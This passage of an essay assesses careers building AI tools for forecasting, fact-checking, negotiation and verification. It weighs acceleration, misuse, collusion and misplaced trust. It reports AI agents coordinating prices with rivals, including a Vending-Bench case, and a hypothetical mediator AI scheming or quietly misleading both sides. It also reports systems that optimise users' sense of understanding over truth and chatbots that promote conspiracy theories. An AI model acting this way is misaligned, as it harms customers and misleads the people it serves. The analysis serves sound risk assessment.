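Because there are few jobs, some organisations have tried to help people start projects. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders 12 weeks of support, from July to October, to work on epistemic and coordination tools. It offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, shared office space in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. At the end, the fellows were to present roadmaps and prototypes to potential funders. The foundation was open to helping some of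 them launch new organisations.

According to what appears to be a reply from the foundation's staff under an article in Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects continued after the fellowship, in several cases with the foundation's support. This is encouraging if you're thinking of starting a project with this kind of help, but the reply doesn't include the projects' names or the number that stopped, so you can't use it to estimate your chances. It also doesn't show that any tool arrived sooner than it otherwise would have. The foundation was considering further fellowships but was uncertain about them.

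People can also start in this field by working with a mentor. MATS's *Oliver Sourbut* describes a stream in which Sourbut, who works at the foundation, helps scholars find a suitable project, such as one on how people can reason better together. This may suit someone who wants to test an idea before founding anything.

### How many people, and which ones

80,000 Hours would like perhaps a few hundred more people to do this work. Forethought thinks that around 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should already be making it a focus, and that the share could easily exceed half once these applications become very important. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter preferred a figure closer to 5%.

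These figures are hard to compare. If "a few hundred" means 300, that is 30% of a field of 1,000 people but only 5% of a field of 6,000. The two percentages also cover the risk-targeted tools that the profile leaves out.

Forethought's figure is high partly because it expects AI to do a growing share of all important work, so people who help direct that work could have much more influence than people who do research themselves. It also considers the area underexplored and sees advantages in entering early. Finally, many people can work on tools in parallel, whereas those who go into politics often compete for a few important positions.

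The commenter expected companies to build most epistemic and coordination tools by default, because politicians and business leaders would want to know which policies will be popular, and negotiation software could help with corporate mergers. The commenter therefore thought most of the value lay in automating research on AI safety, governance and strategy, where companies have less incentive and people in the field already have the relevant expertise. On this view, the profile's tools should get even less than 5%.

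One of the paper's authors agreed that these tools will eventually have markets, but replied that the whole point was to get them even slightly earlier. The author added that one could make the same objection to automated safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race will obviously want it. The commenter had already wondered how much they really disagreed, and later accepted the author's points about which training data to collect. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether a few months matter and whether a small group can gain them. The commenter's prediction about companies has held up for fact-checking and forecasting, but not yet for verification, where a few months might matter most.

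None of the three figures comes from a published calculation, so they shouldn't carry much weight in a decision about one career. 80,000 Hours says it may be underrating the area.

The profile is aimed at entrepreneurial people, but they don't all have to be technical experts. Projects also need product managers, operations staff, and people who can design interfaces that appeal to decision-makers. Before you start, 80,000 Hours advises getting to know people who work on AI safety and testing your ideas on some of them. If you aren't ready, it suggests learning to run projects at any company that does no harm, preferably a technology company, or becoming an expert in a field such as forecasting or diplomacy. You could also join a government agency or international body and keep up with the tools so you can help introduce them there later. 80,000 Hours recommends being ready to switch from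 any of these paths if other problems become more pressing.

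## Checking a project for harm

A project can speed up the development of a useful tool and still do more harm than good. The work might help someone build dangerous AI sooner, the tool might help a small group exploit everyone else, or people might trust the tool more than they should. 80,000 Hours discusses the first two risks but not the third.

### Speeding up dangerous AI

Work on these tools could bring AGI closer by attracting money and attention to AI, or by improving skills that make AI dangerous. For example, 80,000 Hours says that building a system that is great at predicting events might also make AI better at planning, and the organisation thinks AI systems that excel at planning could disempower humans.

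80,000 Hours replies that any extra hype will be tiny next to the billions of dollars that companies already invest. This is convincing about money but less so about AI skills. A small team that publishes a better way to train forecasting systems makes it available to every AI company. Benchmarks carry the same risk, since a benchmark for strategic planning could lead companies to spend much larger budgets on something dangerous.

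80,000 Hours therefore recommends lower-risk applications and considers fact-checking much safer than anything that relies on strategic planning or persuasion. It adds that some acceleration could be worth accepting if the tools seriously help humanity with its biggest challenges.

Forethought distinguishes applications that are peripheral to AI progress from those that contribute to it. Its example of a peripheral application is automated negotiation. Such a tool could bring advanced AI closer by adding to the hype, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably very small. Automating research is different, because progress in one field may help automate research in another, including research on AI itself.

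For work that speeds up AI progress, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. Suppose your work makes a verification tool arrive three months earlier, but also brings the danger forward by a week. You have still gained nearly three months on the danger, but everyone else preparing for it, including people who work on safety research and regulation, has lost a week.

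Forethought agrees with 80,000 Hours that speeding up good tools is usually easier than slowing down dangerous technology, and adds that few people will object to it. If you talk one investor out of funding a dangerous system, another may step in because the financial rewards are so large.

People who favour slowing down could answer that the easier option isn't necessarily the more valuable one. Delaying a danger by three months improves a protective tool's chance of arriving first as much as finishing the tool three months sooner would. The delay also helps every other protective tool, including those nobody has thought of yet. And the freedom to build without permission also helps the builders of dangerous systems, who have far more money.

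The choice between building protective tools and slowing dangerous development looks less stark in the case of verification. A verification tool can't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so it helps only if companies or governments use it to agree on some restraint. Nielsen (2024) counts both strategies as differential technology development in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Forethought itself lists slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, among the ways to keep humanity's options open.

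### Misuse

80,000 Hours acknowledges that better forecasting or negotiation could give a group an illegitimate advantage over others, and in extreme cases help it seize power. Its main reply is the guess that truly malicious people are rare.

Even if that is true, the tools could still do more harm than good. Suppose a harmful use does 20 times as much damage as a good use does good. Each harmful use then cancels out 20 good ones, so the tool is a net benefit only if fewer than 1 in 21 uses, or about 4.8%, are harmful.

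The limit on the share of harmful uses depends heavily on how bad the worst ones are. If a harmful use does twice as much harm as a good use does good, the tool is still beneficial overall as long as fewer than a third of its uses are harmful. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, which may be too low for a tool that helps someone take over a country, the limit is about 0.1%. This is a share of uses rather than users, and a criminal group may use a tool far more often than anyone else.

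Misuse counts against your project only if it wouldn't have happened without the project. 80,000 Hours expects the most powerful groups to have better technology than everyone else by default, so it wants builders to make a dedicated effort to spread these tools widely. If a large company will have its own AI negotiator anyway, a public version may mostly help the people who have to bargain with that company.

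80,000 Hours also draws on Eric Drexler's argument that abundance favours cooperation. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) assumes that resources have diminishing returns, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. Two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and the total is about to grow by 50%. If they share it equally, each ends up with 1.5 times what it had. If one grabs 90%, it ends up with 2.7 times what it had. If a failed grab leaves a country where it started, and every doubling of resources is equally valuable, a grab is better than sharing when its chance of success is above 41%. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, sharing gives each country 1,000 times what it had and a successful grab gives 1,800 times, so a grab is better only if its chance of success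 is above 92%.

This is a good reason for optimism about people who want resources, but a much weaker one about people who want power over others, which Drexler says "remains problematic" even with great abundance. The argument also holds only if leaders foresee the abundance and believe they will get a share, and someone who could misuse a negotiation tool next year may do neither.

A more basic difficulty is that harmful cooperation often doesn't require malice. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours cites *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin points out that everyone may be better off if everyone cooperates, but that a step towards more cooperation isn't necessarily good. Sellers who agree to raise prices are cooperating at their customers' expense, and a lobbyist who bribes a politician is cooperating with the politician.

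This kind of collusion can be impossible to recognise from the outcome. In Buterin's example, independent sellers would charge between $5 and $10 for a product, depending on their costs, while colluding sellers would charge between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 could come from either group.

Collusion is now difficult because conspirators may fail to agree on how to divide the gains, or each may fear that another will back out or tell the authorities. An AI negotiator would help them reach a deal, and an AI verification system could reassure each of them that the others were keeping to it. So tools that might help rival AI companies agree on safety could also help them fix prices.

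AI agents may coordinate prices without anyone asking them to. In *Vending-Bench*, a business simulation by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two AI pricing agents that weighed long-run profits settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Adding more agents eventually lowered prices, which were only 3% above that level with five agents. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm prevented sustained coordination, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not.

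High prices alone don't prove that the agents formed a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) notes that the agents may have misread their market, which would call for a different remedy. It also warns that competition law may not cover AI agents that keep prices high without an agreement, since the law targets agreements between people.

### Which coordination tools to favour

Because of these dangers, Forethought limits what it recommends in its 2026 work on coordination. It wants people to speed up "defence-favoured" tools, which should help the public protect itself more than they help a small group exploit it. Forethought worries that confidential tools in particular could help with price-fixing, organised crime and even coups, and that automated bargaining could make people more selfish if it replaces social arrangements that reward good behaviour.

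80,000 Hours still expects the right versions of these tools to do more good than harm. Larger groups could use them to organise against abuses, and someone will probably build them anyway, with less thought for the risks. It sees little potential for misuse in group discussions that an AI system mediates openly. It also sees little in tools that find weaknesses in an organisation's rules, provided that everyone has access to them. If only a few people had such tools, they could exploit the weaknesses before anyone fixed them.

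Forethought isn't confident about which designs are best, and says it hasn't seen convincing analysis from anyone else. Confidentiality is the hardest part. A government will reveal its war plans to an AI mediator only if the mediator can keep them secret, but the same secrecy would protect two companies fixing prices.

The AI systems inside this infrastructure might also abuse it. A system that negotiates for governments, settles disputes and inspects confidential records would hold a lot of information about everyone's weaknesses. If it had goals of its own, or if someone had tampered with it, it could favour one side or quietly mislead both. In an online discussion of Forethought's article, one of its authors considered tampering more urgent, since many applications could run on systems not much stronger than today's, which seem less capable of effective scheming.

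The author also suggested running older, cheaper models in parallel and investigating any disagreements. This should catch a newer model that behaves oddly, but may not help if the models share a weakness. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems with overlapping training data could come to frame problems and judge evidence in the same ways. In that case, two mediators might agree because they have the same bias.

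### Misplaced trust

A tool can mislead people even if its builders and users all mean well, so the rarity of malicious people doesn't prevent this harm. For example, tools could steer beliefs away from the truth without anyone detecting it, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment.

Suppose a company builds an AI system to clarify difficult ideas. It can't directly measure whether an explanation is right, so it trains the system to give explanations that users find helpful. The system may learn to make people feel that they understand, even when they don't, and more training will make it better at this. The company sees the helpfulness scores rise and assumes the system is improving.

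The risk is greatest for philosophical questions because their answers are hard to check. Forethought's most extreme example is that humanity might hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or fail to treat digital minds with the moral seriousness they deserve. A second AI system could check the first, but its subtle errors would matter too, and they might compound.

There is evidence that people are poor judges of whether an AI system is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, the chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the theory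 as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them, so user ratings would have favoured the misleading version.

Costello and colleagues also found that after a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the chatbot stayed about as good at debunking. But belief still rose, even though fewer than 6% of the chatbot's claims in favour of the theories were clearly false under that instruction. A tool can probably mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them, and a sentence-by-sentence fact-check would miss this.

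Trust lock-in makes such errors harder to correct. Forethought uses the term for undeserved trust that persists because a tool is already widely used. People trust tools that others use, which leads them to adopt those tools too, and a popular assistant can also recommend itself and disparage its rivals. The process could start with someone who wants to manipulate the public, or just with a mediocre product that came out early. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so new models may also inherit early errors.

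Using a tool also won't necessarily make people less dependent on it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI made people believe less misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to recognise it on their own.

This seems to be an argument against releasing tools early. Forethought replies that some tool will benefit from coming first, and that it might be bad if the people who worry about lock-in leave this advantage to others. That is a fair reason for a careful team to move quickly, but only if the team can tell when its tool is wrong.

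The proposed remedies try to give people that ability. Forethought wants tools that outsiders can audit, with records they can inspect when people dispute which tool deserves trust. Marchal and colleagues also want an AI system to state how it weighed conflicting evidence and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. The explanation has to match the system's actual reasoning, and current models' explanations often don't.

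In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests creating an independent organisation to evaluate the truthfulness of popular AI systems. This could also help with insufficient trust, since people may ignore a good tool if they can't tell it from a bad one. Audits and evaluations should work well against a tool that invents sources or favours its owner's products. They will help less with moral reasoning, because the auditors don't have the right answers either.

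### Running two projects through the profile's tests

80,000 Hours suggests choosing projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to advance dangerous capabilities, and that are more useful for good than for harm, or at least hard to misuse. It warns that applying these tests is much harder than stating them.

A fact-checking aid could show short, sourced notes beside misleading claims. A general version is not very neglected, since SpaceXAI already runs a large program like this on X. A version that checks what local councils say about their own spending would have fewer paying customers, which leaves more room for a charity. Either version would mostly search for sources and compare them with claims, which seems unlikely to make AI much more dangerous. A chatbot that argues with users until they change their minds would be riskier, because improving it means making AI more persuasive.

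Fact-checking also does fairly well on misuse. A political party could run the same software with biased sources, but it can already publish propaganda, and readers can follow the links. Wide use is a bigger risk. If millions of people rely on one aid, a flaw in it affects all of them, and the share of harmful uses can jump from almost zero to a large fraction. A builder should therefore publish the aid's sources and past errors and let outsiders test it from the start. With those precautions, the local version passes all three tests reasonably well.

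An automated negotiator is harder to judge. Companies will pay for help with contracts and mergers, so a commercial version isn't neglected. Forethought expects adoption to be slower in diplomacy and society-wide coordination than in business, which leaves more for others to do in those areas.

Forethought's view that negotiation is peripheral to AI progress eases the worry about dangerous capabilities, but the risk depends on how you build the tool. Training a new model to win negotiations would reward strategic planning and persuasion, the two skills 80,000 Hours would avoid advancing. Adding a good interface to an existing model and asking it to look for deals that suit everyone would advance them much less.

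Competing companies could easily misuse the negotiator by using it privately to fix prices. A safer pilot might help several towns share a water supply, with residents represented in the talks and the final agreement made public. The people most likely to suffer from a bad deal could then object to it.

Even this pilot's builders face an awkward choice about whether to publish its code. Publishing it would let outsiders check that the mediator is fair, but it would also let a cartel run its own copy. If the builders keep the code private, they can refuse to serve the cartel, but the towns have to trust that the mediator is fair. One compromise is to give independent auditors full access to the code, but otherwise keep it private and control who can use the service. This won't stop a cartel that can build its own negotiator.
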